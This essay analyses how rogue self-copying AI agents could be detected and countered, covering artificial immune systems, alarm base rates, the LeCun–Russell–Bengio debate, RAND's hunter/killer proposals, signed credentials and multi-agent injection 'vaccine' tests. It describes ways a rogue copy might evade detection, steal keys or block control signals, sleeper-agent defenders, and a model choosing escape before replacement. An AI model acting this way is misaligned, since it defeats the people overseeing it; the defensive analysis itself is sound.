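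His design therefore treated unfamiliar code only as a reason for closer inspection. One component detected new or changed files, and others checked whether they behaved or looked like viruses. The version that IBM went on to develop then tried to get the suspect file to infect other programs on a test machine. If it did, it was a virus, and the system worked out a signature and a repair. Repair was often possible because most viruses leave the infected program in working order, since a broken program would attract attention.

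By 1995, IBM was already selling a neural network that told infected programs from clean ones, but its computer immune system was still a prototype, according to *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart et al., 1995). *An immune system for cyberspace* (1997) reports that the immune system could derive and send out a cure for an unknown virus within minutes, and that IBM expected to offer a pilot in late 1997.

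The kill signal came from IBM's study of virus incidents in a large group of PCs, which found surprisingly few infected machines in well-protected businesses. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) suggests this was because people checked a machine's neighbours when they found it infected. A model with this rule could account for the low numbers, though that does not prove the checks were the cause. The paper proposed that networks could do the same automatically. An infected machine sends its neighbours a kill signal, which is a warning with the virus's signature and the repair. If a neighbour finds the virus, it cleans itself and passes the warning on. Otherwise it only keeps the signature.

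The warning spreads along the same paths as the virus and stops on its own when no infected machines remain. Only a message copies itself, and only between machines whose owners have installed the program that receives it. Nobody has to break into a machine, but machines without the program get no protection.

A bad signature could also spread this way. If it matched a common legitimate program, every machine with that program would wrongly detect an infection and pass the warning on. Something similar happened in April 2010, when the security company McAfee sent out an ordinary update from a central server. A signature in the update matched part of Windows XP, and thousands of healthy computers kept restarting.

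### Scale, drift and danger

Critics of negative selection have usually objected first to the amount of computation it requires. With LISYS's settings, the formula predicts that only about one random candidate in 120 million would avoid matching any of the 3,900 patterns. But about three quarters of the detectors in the simulations had finished training at any given time, so survival must have been far more common. The formula assumes that normal patterns are random, whereas real connections resemble one another and leave more room for detectors. Forrest and colleagues had likewise found in 1994 that real programs were much easier to protect than random strings. Detectors in LISYS also met only the patterns that came up during their four days of training. But LISYS covered only 50 computers and left out their busiest services, so its success is weak evidence of how much computation it would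 take to monitor all the traffic of a large company.

Drift is harder to fix, because what counts as normal keeps changing. Somayaji and Forrest thought it infeasible to eliminate false alarms. People keep doing legitimate things that a system has not seen before, and the same action, such as changing a configuration file, may be legitimate or hostile depending on who does it. A detector can keep learning, as LISYS and pH did, but then an attacker may be able to train it to treat his attack as normal. After a burst of abnormal calls, pH discarded what it had recently learned about the program, which helps against a sudden attack but much less against a patient one. LISYS had a similar weakness, because an intruder who made his odd connections rarely enough would never reach the ten matches needed for an alarm.

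In 1994, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed the "danger theory", which holds that the immune system responds to signs of damage, such as distress signals from injured cells, rather than to foreignness as such. This would explain why the body tolerates food and harmless bacteria. Hofmeyr and Forrest accepted part of this theory and hoped to replace LISYS's human operator with an automatic sign of damage. In the 2000s, computer scientists built detectors that raise an alarm only when unusual activity coincides with trouble, such as a program crashing or a sudden jump in traffic. This should reduce false alarms, but the defender has to choose what counts as trouble, and the detectors miss malware that does no visible damage.

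Negative selection seems to have had little influence on commercial products, while behaviour monitoring has had much more. Security software for company computers now watches which programs start which others, what files they touch and what they contact, and combines this with signatures and machine learning. Much of Kephart's design is also standard practice. Antivirus companies automatically run suspicious files in isolated test machines and send the resulting signatures to customers, often within minutes, though the warnings go through the company's servers rather than from neighbour to neighbour. Darktrace, a British company founded in 2013, sold its software as the "Enterprise Immune System". It learns the usual activity of a network and can respond by restricting a device to that activity, an approach similar to pH's.

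### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even with a good detector, the rarer the target, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a defender checks 10 million machines, of which 1,000 host a rogue AI copy. The detector catches 99% of the copies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other machines. It raises 990 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

Even if the detector caught every rogue copy, still only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. The table shows the share of correct alarms for different numbers of rogue copies, again among 10 million machines and with 99% detection.

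| Machines with a rogue copy | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms | 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The same detector is reliable at the height of an outbreak but nearly useless at the start, when few machines are infected and most alarms are false. Defenders need to respond early to outpace a worm, but if they act on the first alarms, they will mostly hit uninfected machines. If they wait until the alarms are reliable, the copies have time to spread.

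How a defender should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the example with 1,000 copies, shutting down every flagged machine would stop about ten legitimate machines for each rogue copy. That is worth doing only if leaving a rogue copy running does more than ten times as much harm as shutting down a legitimate machine. One person could check each alarm first, but at ten minutes per alarm, the 10,989 alarms would take most of a working year, and the detector would raise new ones whenever it ran again.

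A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Such a test, with the same error rates and applied only to the flagged machines, would leave about 980 rogue copies and 10 legitimate machines flagged. But if both tests react to the same thing, such as a program that runs all night without a person, the second will often repeat the first's mistakes. If it flags half of the legitimate machines that the first flagged, only about 16% of the remaining alarms are correct.

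### What might give away a rogue AI copy

If a developer has never released a model's weights, finding them on a disk outside the company would be enough to identify a rogue copy, because nobody else is entitled to run the model. A thief could defeat a simple file comparison, though, by encrypting the weights or altering them slightly. Finding open weights proves nothing, because millions of people may lawfully have them. An agent that rents its model is harder still to identify, because its files may all be ordinary, like those of Alice's forgotten copy. It is the nearest equivalent of the virus that Forrest and colleagues feared, one made entirely from normal pieces.

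IBM tested for viruses by luring a suspect program into copying itself. The same test would be weaker evidence that an agent is hostile, because the agent may be copying itself at its owner's request.

Usually the defender can't read the files anyway, and has to rely on what the copy does. No single company sees all of it.

| Who could notice | Possible sign | Lawful activity that looks the same |
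|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | An account that rents new servers by program, sends each a few small files, and then makes steady calls to a model | A business that adds servers automatically when demand rises |
| Model provider | Calls at all hours without human pauses, or the same personality text arriving from several accounts | A customer-service bot, or one owner running several agents |
| Email and payment firms | Throwaway accounts that open in quick succession | Software testers and people who guard their privacy |
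| Owner of a GPU server | A very large incoming file, followed by constant heavy use | An employee who has downloaded an open model |

The model provider may be best placed to spot a rogue copy, because an agent has to send text with every call and that text may reveal what it is doing. If the copy runs an open model on its own server, no provider receives that text, and the large file transfer is one of the few signs left. A copy that got there by breaking in also leaves the traces of an ordinary intrusion, which are probably the most useful signs, since no lawful agent needs to exploit a security hole in a stranger's machine. But firms usually notice an intrusion long after such a copy would be up and running.

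One experiment suggests how rare the target may be. Palisade Research put decoy servers on the internet for about three months, ending in early 2025. The servers contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a human or a simple script would not, and the researchers also measured how quickly attackers replied. They identified eight possible AI agents in more than eight million attacks. The proportion must have changed since then, as models have become much better at hacking. The method can detect that an attacker is an AI system, but not whether anybody is in charge of it. No published detector seems to have been tested on rogue copies in the wild, so nobody knows whether the 99% and 0.1% in the example are realistic.

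A copy that adapts would be even harder to detect. It could space out its purchases, pause at night or imitate a small online shop, just as a patient intruder could stay below LISYS's threshold.

Traffic can't show whether anybody controls a copy, so a hosting company could ask the account holder. It could slow the suspicious server, as pH slowed programs, and restore full speed when somebody answers. This would be little trouble for a legitimate customer who reads his email. But a rogue agent that opened the account itself also reads the email and can write a convincing reply. The company would have to ask someone whose identity it had already checked, and many hosting companies collect little more than an email address and a payment.

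## The argument that defensive AIs would defeat rogue ones

People who expect defensive AIs to defeat rogue ones have argued mostly about which side would be stronger and paid little attention to how a defender would recognise its target. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their best-known exchange with critics, which took place in 2019 in the comments under a Facebook post. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in Scientific American that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate.

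Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy problem. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The plan that earns the most reward includes pressing the button, although the robot was not given a goal of surviving.

LeCun replied that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, and that people could physically attack even a superintelligent machine. He also argued that a second machine, built only to neutralise the hostile one, "will win every time, if given similar amounts of computing resources", because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador suggested "protector robots" whose only goal was to stop other robots from killing people. He assumed they would be at least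 as well armed as the coffee robot, which would make attacking humans a bad plan for it. LeCun added that such defenders would be more like police than soldiers, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans.

By January 2024 LeCun's argument had changed. In 2019 he had argued that a defensive AI would beat a rogue one with equal resources because the defender was specialised. He now told TIME that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, and summed this up as "my good AI against your bad AI". He expected the good AIs to be smarter because open publication of AI research would keep well-meaning people ahead. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* summarises his position in a public debate in 2023 in much the same way.

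The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more careful version in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He expected several generations of AI systems to come between those of 2023 and one that could kill everybody, and thought people could get useful work out of them. The hostile system would have to invent its weapons in secret, while the helpful ones would have all the computing power and data they wanted, and human colleagues willing to run their experiments. Alexander thought that systems able to stop a hostile AI with these advantages would arrive before one able to win without them. He still put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33%.

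In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nouri (2025) called for a "digital immune system" of AI models trained on normal activity and known attacks. The models would spot deviations and contain them, perhaps before any human noticed. Nouri was mainly worried about people who misuse AI, and his examples are power grids, laboratories that make DNA to order, and disinformation. The models would stay on the systems they protect, much like the commercial descendants of the artificial immune systems of the 1990s. Because they wouldn't need to pursue threats onto other people's machines, his proposal is easier to defend than LeCun's, but it is also less ambitious.

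### Specialised and general machines

Specialised machines sometimes beat more general ones by a wide margin. An ordinary chess program on a phone beats language models that can also write code and translate Finnish. But the rules of chess are fixed, whereas a rogue AI copy can change how it spreads, where it gets its money and what it looks like from outside. A machine that must neutralise the copy whatever it does has a task almost as broad as its opponent's, so it is unclear how specialised such a machine could be. A specialised defence failed in 2003, when the Navy's antivirus program had been updated to recognise Blaster but did not stop Welchia.

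LeCun also pointed out that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. Similarly, in the Qakbot operation, a library of about 11 KB stopped the malware because the FBI held the botnet's keys and the malware already had a shutdown command. In both cases, something simple defeated something more complicated by exploiting a specific weakness. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses too, so this doesn't favour defenders.

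Nouri writes that off-the-shelf chatbots won't defend the grid but specialised systems can. His evidence is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems found and repaired software flaws. However, the leading entries combined conventional bug-finding tools with general-purpose language models from the big AI companies. They were specialised largely through the program wrapped around the models, and an attacker can write such a program too.

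### Computing power

The claim that defenders would have more computing power is stronger. The companies that own the large data centres operate lawfully, while a rogue copy has to pay for hardware or break into somebody else's. Air and colleagues thought the main bottleneck would be the number of GPU servers a rogue copy could reach and exploit. They thought a botnet of home computers would not make up for a shortage of these servers, since few home computers can run a large model. A rogue copy that carries its own weights would therefore often run a small model while its pursuers used the best available.

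However, defence depends on how much computing power somebody actually devotes to it. Nouri complains that most of the AI companies' investment still goes into making general-purpose models more capable. Adding computing power also helps only if that is what the defenders lack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the case for fast defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario of AI takeover. He argued that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could by then have fitted our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

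The argument seems fair as engineering, but the second-strongest AI in the scenario needs the consent of every building's owner, and the strongest does not. Microsoft had far more resources than Blaster's author and released its patch 26 days before the worm appeared, but Blaster still spread because many computer owners had not installed the patch.

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate and later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a rogue AI could choose whichever kind of attack most favours the attacker. For example, it could quietly develop a biological weapon and release it all at once, while the defenders still had to find a cure. Armies mostly avoid such weapons because they might kill their own side, but that would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.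 A hunter agent that found the responsible copy after the release would be too late to prevent the attack.

### Numbers and open cooperation

Bengio was answering a popular argument for publishing powerful models, which holds that if everybody had one, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He doubted that a majority would reliably defeat a rogue minority. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has given several reasons why it might not, in a passage Max Ra quoted on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. Byrnes argues that out-of-control AIs can steal resources, manipulate people by lying, and cause blackouts, wars and pandemics, and that they don't need agreement from many humans with different beliefs and goals.

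Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people might not trust the good systems enough to let them act. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person at most tasks.) He thinks better cybersecurity and international coordination are unlikely to be enough. The remedies that might work are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AIs that humans can no longer correct. Relying on such AIs would give up the main protection against a defender that goes wrong.

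Max Ra answered that the human environment would be very hostile to AIs that nobody had verified, or that turned out to lie, cheat and steal. An agent caught stealing can lose access to its server, model provider and bank account on the same day, while a lawful defender keeps all three. The defender gains this advantage only once somebody catches the rogue agent, and the advantage is smaller against a copy that runs its own model on a stolen server.

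Botnet takedowns give some idea of how well defenders cooperate. CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four of Glassworm's command channels at once, and agencies from seven countries acted together against Qakbot. But Qakbot was about sixteen years old by then, and police had worked on Sality for nine years before they disrupted it. Defenders coordinated only after the malware had done most of its harm. Byrnes's asymmetry seems real here, and the law adds to it by limiting what defenders may do on other people's machines.

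Those long careers also weaken Alexander's point about secrecy. Secrecy would hinder a rogue system with catastrophic plans far more than one that only runs scams to pay for its server, because inventing a weapon unnoticed is much harder than staying online unnoticed. A research project needs equipment, data and a lot of computing power. Alexander also expected AIs planning a revolt to have to discuss it at length, which would give people a chance to intercept their messages, but a copy with modest aims has no need for such discussions.

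### Defenders that copy themselves

Letting defenders replicate is one way to get many of them quickly. In the comments under *Personality Self-Replicators*, a reader suggested that an "immune system" against rogue agents shouldn't be hard to add, since anyone can start a self-replicating agent. The reply was that defensive agents would not, by default, have the privileged position of immune cells, which the body recognises and supplies. Other things being equal, they would lose out to replicators that use no resources on being useful. They might also mutate in harmful directions, as immune cells do in leukaemia.

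A simple calculation shows how strong the competition objection is. Suppose that both kinds of agent pay for new copies out of their earnings, and that hostile agents double every week. If defensive agents spend half their earnings on hunting, they double only every two weeks. After ten weeks, one hostile agent has become 1,024 and one defensive agent has become 32. This overstates the gap because it ignores the copies that defenders remove, but defenders would have to be very good hunters to close it.

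The objection assumes that defenders must earn their own resources. Another participant answered that people would pay for the defensive agents and cut off the hostile ones, giving the defenders a privileged position. The writer who raised the objection then suggested that a recognised authority could cryptographically sign each defender's credentials, with an expiry date after which the agent shuts itself down. The same writer thought letting defenders reproduce was probably a bad idea. If defenders don't reproduce, the competition objection mostly disappears, but their number depends on how much funding they receive.

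Defenders need funding early. Suppose hostile copies again double every week and a fixed force of defenders can remove 1,000 of them a week. The force can eliminate them only if there are fewer than about 1,440 copies when it starts (1,000 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If it starts against 1,000 copies, it eliminates them in under two weeks. If it starts against 2,000, there are more than 10,000 four weeks later. The defenders can respond by enlarging the force, and their greater resources would matter here, provided somebody authorises the money within days.

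### Whether the defenders stay loyal

Russell called Zador's protector robots "frankly terrifying" and remarked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. He did not explain further, but Bengio took his objection to be that the defenders would carry weapons and could have the same misaligned goals as the robots they guarded against, which might leave people worse off.

LeCun's comparison with police was partly an answer to this. A rule that defenders may act only against AI systems would be useful, but people dispute whether defenders would follow it. Even a defender that did could harm people, because AI systems run on people's computers and do their work. If it deleted Alice's agent by mistake, Alice would lose something even though the defender had acted only against an AI system. TIME's interviewer objected to the analogy because police have a monopoly on the use of force, which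 nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful model. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have that monopoly.

LeCun had a better argument in 2019, when he said that AI systems would be much easier to control than people because their designers can change their objectives directly. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had evidently put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. By LeCun's own account, the company had stopped maximising clicks and then time spent in the app, so he could say that it had also corrected the mistake. Language models have since made direct correction harder. As Bengio notes, engineers design how such a system learns but do not directly design what it learns, so they have no line of code to edit to change its objective.

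LeCun also suggested that a second, equally powerful AI could set the first one's objectives. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces fakes and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the other network ends up producing the one kind of output that fools it best. A fixed defender would have the same weakness against a rogue system that keeps adapting.

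Alexander described the worst case for his own argument. A clever enough AI with a hidden flaw in its motives would behave well until it had a chance to act on them. Asking such systems for protection against a future hostile AI would be like setting up an anti-Soviet military unit made up entirely of Soviet spies. Having many defenders helps less if they are all alike. Suppose that each of ten defenders has a 10% chance of carrying such a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten defenders have one is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies of a single model, the chance is one in ten. Defenders from different developers would be safer, but their flaws would not be fully independent because developers use similar data and training methods.

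There is little direct evidence about how a hunter agent would behave. Tests of whether models replicate spontaneously have given conflicting results. A hunter agent would work in conditions more like those of the experiment in which over half of the models tried to replicate, with computing power available and pressure to finish its task.

Bengio has since become more hopeful, according to Fortune (2026). At LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, he is working on what he calls Scientist AI. The podcast 80,000 Hours (2026), which interviewed him in April, describes it as an approach that builds powerful systems around honesty and uncertainty. A system that only estimates whether a program is a rogue copy would avoid Russell's objection to armed defenders. Somebody else would still have to remove the copy, and the longer that took, the less the defenders would gain from speed. In mid-2026, the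 pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed a different approach, "guardian angels" that imitate a single user's personality and values. This might make a defender loyal to its user, but how it treated other people would depend on the user.

An outsider could also take control of a loyal defensive AI. Nouri wants defensive AI to meet the same security standards as any other national-security asset, because it would operate deep inside critical infrastructure. Hajime's update channel posed a similar danger.

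### Whether early rogue systems would be weak

Optimists can accept much of this and still reply that defenders will get plenty of practice. LeCun expects slow progress. Brown University quoted him in April 2026 as saying that within five years people might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI. Alexander also expected gradual improvement. On this view the first rogue systems will be clumsy, defenders will catch them, and each failure will teach people something about the next. A model with goals of its own might even have a reason to act too soon. If its developer will replace it within months, it may prefer a poor chance of escape now to no chance later.

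In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators* in March 2026, its author gave a more specific reason to expect a mild first wave. Open models were still bad at long tasks, so a rogue agent would need a leading commercial model, and the few companies selling access to such models could cut it off. Another commenter expected open models to match the leading models of that time within six to nine months, so defenders would lose this advantage around the end of 2026. In Air and colleagues' tests that May, the best open model still succeeded less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

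The period of weakness could be short, since Claude models took only nine months to go from rarely passing that test to usually passing it. Defenders may also learn less from early failures than optimists hope, because they catch the systems that hide badly while those that hide well keep running. Alexander thought that a competent sleeper agent would never give an obvious warning, because failing obviously would achieve none of its goals.

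### Which disagreements evidence could settle

LeCun's original claim is testable on a small scale. Researchers could release self-copying agents on a sealed network and give the defenders the same computing power as the attackers, then a tenth as much, then ten times as much. They could compare specialized defensive tools with a general model, counting the surviving copies and the legitimate machines that the defenders damaged. The attackers would have to be free to change tactics, because otherwise the test would favor specialized tools, as chess does. The Palisade experiments do not test the claim, because their targets had no defenders.

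A drill could also measure how well defenders cooperate. Hosting companies, model providers and payment firms could agree to let a harmless agent rent a server and copy itself somewhere in their systems, without their staff knowing when. The time they took to find it and shut down the last copy would indicate how much of their advantage in resources defenders can use in practice. Max Ra's hostile environment would look realistic if this took hours, but if it took weeks, rogue copies could multiply beyond what defenders could handle.

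The loyalty of defensive AIs is harder to test. Researchers could train some defenders to spare certain rogue copies, hide them among honest defenders, and ask auditors to identify them. If the auditors failed, that would weaken the argument that defensive AIs would win. Even if they succeeded, the test would show only that they can find the kinds of flaws people know how to plant, and a system that hid its motives better would still pass.

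Part of the dispute is about how much risk to accept. Bengio suggested in 2019 that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. Better evidence might change the percentage, but they could still disagree about how high it needs to be. The post *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the agents it describes to computer viruses. Against those agents, defenders that usually work would be worth having, as long as their mistakes do less harm than the agents do.

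## What a hunter agent would need and how it could fail

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered a much worse case than agents that resemble computer viruses. He assumed that an AI system had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He asked what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice.

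One option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage the computers below. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take an estimated 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary buildings might protect much of the equipment, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Another option was to shut down the internet. The domain name system turns website names into numeric addresses, and nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States. But a capable AI system could use the numeric addresses directly, and a shutdown would at best stop it from spreading, without removing existing copies. The remaining option was to release software that would hunt down the copies.

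### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer describes two kinds of software for this. Digital vermin, an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as they could and use up the computing power on useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI little to run on. Hunter/killer AI would spread to the machines running the rogue AI and remove it. Both are counter-replicators, but only hunter/killer AI is a hunter agent in the sense used here.

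| Capability | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Break into machines and keep running there | The same |
| Acting on the rogue AI | Compete with it for computing power | Disrupt, contain or remove it while it adapts |
| Changing itself | Needed, to settle on unfamiliar machines | Not on Vermeer's list |
| Human control | A kill switch, desirable but optional | Must stay under human control or reliably share human aims |

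Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that defenders could break into machines, since the rogue AI would presumably have the same skill. But defenders with that skill might still lack access. Vermeer notes in a footnote that his argument assumes the rogue AI has not protected the machines it holds against the vermin. Attackers commonly close the hole they came in by, and a rogue AI would have good reason to do the same. The vermin could then take only the machines the rogue AI had not yet reached, and how many they took would depend mostly on the head-start ratio.

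The one real advantage of vermin is that they don't need a detector that can pick out a rogue copy, because they slow down every program on a machine. But they slow the owner's programs just as much. Suppose a rogue copy and the owner's program each get half of a processor's time. If nine vermin processes join them and all eleven share the processor equally, each gets about 9%, so the rogue copy and the owner's program both run at less than a fifth of their former speed.

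Vermin would also do much less against an agent that rents its model, because such an agent mostly waits for replies from the model provider's servers and needs very little computing power of its own. Vermin would work best against copies that carry their own weights, but those copies run on GPU servers, which are probably the hardest to break into.

Vermeer calls both designs tools, meaning narrow AI models with little or no agency. This seems inconsistent with the table, because a program that rewrites itself to colonise unfamiliar machines while an intelligent opponent tries to delete it doesn't seem narrow or lacking in agency. If no narrow program could do the job, the defenders would be releasing something closer to a second rogue AI and relying on it to have the right aims.

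### Restraint, computing power and the kill switch

Vermeer sees this problem most clearly in hunter/killer AI, which must be able to beat the rogue AI and still stay under control. He suspects that no system could do both. A hunter that has to stay within limits may lose to a rogue AI that doesn't, while a hunter as independent as its opponent might win and then be out of control itself. A second AI system could watch the hunter and block forbidden actions, but Vermeer thinks this might also make the hunter too weak to compete.

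One reason for hope, he says, is that the pursuers could have whole data centres to themselves. If capability depends on computing power, this might make up for the restraints.

That depends on the kind of restraint. Suppose a hunter needs 20 minutes of computing to examine a machine and plan a removal, and a person then takes 10 minutes to approve it. Ten times the computing power might cut the 20 minutes to two, but the total would only fall from 30 minutes to 12. Even more computing power could save at most another two minutes. Defenders with enough computing power could run a second AI system to check every action, but that wouldn't help if the rules required a person to decide.

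A hunter under human control also needs somebody to order it to start. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A committee like that could decide whether to release hunters, but it could not review what they did on each machine.

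Vermeer lists the vermin's kill switch as optional because he thinks stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards in an emergency on this scale, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Shoch and Hupp's stop packet worked at PARC because no adversary on their network was trying to send it. If hunters obey a stop command, anyone who can forge the command can switch them all off at once.

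A hunter with an expiry date, like Welchia, can stop without a command that someone could forge. But Welchia read the date from the infected machine, and a rogue AI that controls a machine can set its clock forward to make the hunter expire early. Hunters could instead stop unless they regularly received a signed message telling them to continue. The rogue AI could not forge this message without the signing key, but it might block the message, which would stop the hunters on the machines it controlled and let it keep running there. Requiring the message may still be the best choice, since this failure leaves fewer programs running out of control.

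Vermeer suggests using hunters or vermin first, then an internet shutdown to hamper whatever survives, and the nuclear option last. The order also matters for control, because a shutdown would cut the hunters off from their supervisors.

He judges AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. This is a weak endorsement, because the other options were nuclear explosions and shutting down the internet. He considered only options with global reach, so he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. For a smaller outbreak, those measures would be the obvious alternatives to a hunter agent, and he says they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

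### Signed passes that expire

Even a hunter that worked would look much like its target. It would move between servers, run without a person and call a model all day, so hosting companies and model providers would tend to shut it down along with the rogue copies. Comments under *Personality Self-Replicators* suggest signed credentials, which would help to prevent this. Each credential would contain the agent's identifier and a time stamp, and a recognised organisation would sign it with its private key. A password would be simpler, but somebody would eventually leak it.

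Digital signatures use a pair of keys, one that the organisation keeps secret and one that it publishes. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the published one, so a hosting company could verify a pass without contacting the organisation. The time stamp limits how long the pass is valid.

The security of the scheme depends first on the signing key. Qakbot's administrators lost control of their botnet partly because the FBI obtained their keys, and a rogue AI that stole the organisation's key could issue itself unlimited passes. But Sality's operator protected his botnet with signatures for over twenty years, and in 2026 investigators still had no way to send it an uninstaller. An organisation that only signed passes might keep its key as secure as he did.

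Individual passes are harder to protect, because hunters carry them onto machines that the opponent controls. A signature proves that a pass is genuine but not that whoever presents it is the agent it was issued to. To prove that too, the hunter could use its own secret key to answer a fresh challenge at each check. But a rogue AI that controls the machine can probably read the hunter's memory and copy that key as well.

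This is why the expiry time matters. Suppose rogue copies capture one in a thousand of a force of 10,000 hunters every day, and the defenders replace the losses. If passes last 30 days, a stolen one has 15 days left on average, so the rogue copies hold about 150 valid passes at any time. If passes last an hour, they usually hold none. But every hunter then has to reach the signing organisation once an hour, so the rogue AI could cut hunters off by blocking that contact, just as it could by blocking a message to continue. According to the post, the best compromise should depend on how often passes leak.

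The organisation could also revoke a pass early. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, a scheme in which agents have verifiable identities, a tamper-resistant log records what they do, and other agents can see when someone has revoked an identity. Revocation only helps if somebody notices the theft, and a careful thief would use the pass sparingly to avoid detection.

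In the other version of the proposal, an agent proves its legitimacy by showing that it runs on trusted servers, such as a security agency's own. This removes most of the risk of capture, but the agent can't enter the machines where the rogue copies are. It would have to gather evidence from outside and ask the hosting company, model provider or payment firm to act. That would probably be enough against agents that rent their models, but those companies can stop such agents anyway.

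A valid pass doesn't prove that its holder has found the right target. It could make errors worse, because hosting companies would be less likely to question an agent with official credentials.

### What engineers have built

The nearest thing to a real hunter programme is DARPA's Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), announced in 2017, well before today's AI agents existed. It sought ways to find networks infected by a botnet, whose owners might not know about the infection, and to enter them through known security holes. Autonomous software agents would then move through each network, find the botnet's program and neutralise it without disturbing anything else. Nobody seems to have published results from a removal on strangers' machines, so HACCS mainly shows that a government took the idea seriously enough to pay for it. Its design keeps the weakness Weaver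 and Ellis pointed out, because it relies on known holes that the botnet's operator may have closed.

A research group under NATO's science organisation published a design for a defensive agent to protect a military vehicle or drone that hostile software had infected and that had lost contact with its operators, so that nobody could repair it remotely. The agent would run on the vehicle's computers, observe what was happening, plan a response, carry it out and learn from the result. It might have to delete programs, but only on the machine where it ran and within rules its owners had set. The designers expected hostile software to search for the agent and try to destroy it, so they wanted it to be hard to find.

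The agent is a resident defender because it is restricted to its own machine, which also limits the damage from an error to one vehicle. The design was a plan for future research.

The best results come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which tested repairing software flaws instead of removing rogue copies. In the final in August 2025, seven automated systems examined about 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about, and supplied repairs for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average.

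Such systems could help against rogue AI copies by closing the holes they use. They produce patches for the software's maintainers, so nobody has to break into a computer. But owners still have to install the patches, and many had not done so when Blaster struck. The ability to find flaws is also first on both of Vermeer's lists, so progress on it helps rogue copies as well as hunter agents.

### Vaccines and cures among AI agents

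Researchers have tested something closer to an immune system on groups of AI agents that work together by exchanging messages. An attacker gets a malicious instruction to one agent, which acts on it and passes it to others. The attack spreads through messages, so it doesn't require copying a model or breaking into another computer.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and one that controlled the laboratory robot. They gave the manager a normal research task, waited until the agents had processed two messages, and then sent another agent an instruction that would cause an explosion if the group followed it. They counted a run as safe if no agent started the explosive reaction.

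They tried four defences, applying them to every agent before the run began. Two were general safety instructions. The other two were "vaccines", false memories of having already received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues. The remembered request was unrelated to chemistry. In one example, somebody asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

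| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each figure comes from 180 runs, 36 with each of five OpenAI models. The active vaccine did better than no defence by 24 runs, which is probably a real difference. It did better than the active instruction by only four runs, which could easily be chance. So telling the agents to resist and warn others worked about as well as giving them a memory of having done so.

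The results behind these averages differed widely between models. With GPT-4o mini, the smallest of the later models, half of the undefended runs ended in an explosion, and the passive vaccine made no difference. The active vaccine raised the share of safe runs to 86.1%. A newer version of GPT-4o was safe in every run with the passive vaccine. All of these models are now old, and stronger ones may do better or worse.

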